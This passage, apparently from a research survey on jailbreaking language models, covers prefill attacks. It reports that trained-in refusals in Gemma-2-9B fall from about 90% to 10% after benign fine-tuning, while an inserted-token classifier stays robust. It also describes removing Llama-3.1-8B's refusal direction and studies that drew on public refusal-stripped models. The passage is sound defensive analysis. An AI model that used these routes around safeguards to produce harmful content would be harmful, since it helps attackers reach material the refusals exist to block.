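That leaves behaviour trained into the parameters, through recovery or consistency training for example, but even unrelated training can weaken it. The retrained Gemma-2-9B refused about 90% of requests after a 100-token prefill, but only about 10% after 50 steps of ordinary instruction training on harmless examples. A developer who adapted the model to a new task could therefore remove the protection without meaning to. The classifier that reads inserted tokens held up much better. It still stopped over 99% of these attacks after 1,000 steps, and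 about 90% after training on harmful examples. This shows that a model can keep representing harm after it has stopped refusing, but the classifier can't stop someone who never runs it.

An attacker can also edit the parameters directly, as Kuo and colleagues did when they removed Llama-3.1-8B's refusal direction. This takes more skill than typing the start of a reply, so training against prefills could still stop people who don't know how to edit a model. But one person can make the edit and publish the edited model for everyone else.

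Several of the studies in this section relied on models like that. The long prefills for *J-Anchor* came from a public copy of Gemma 3 27B with its refusals removed, and Gautam and colleagues wrote theirs with a similar version of Gemma 3 12B. Cao and colleagues got their harmful answers from Dolphin, a public model trained without refusals. An attacker could get an answer from the same kind of model without planting anything.
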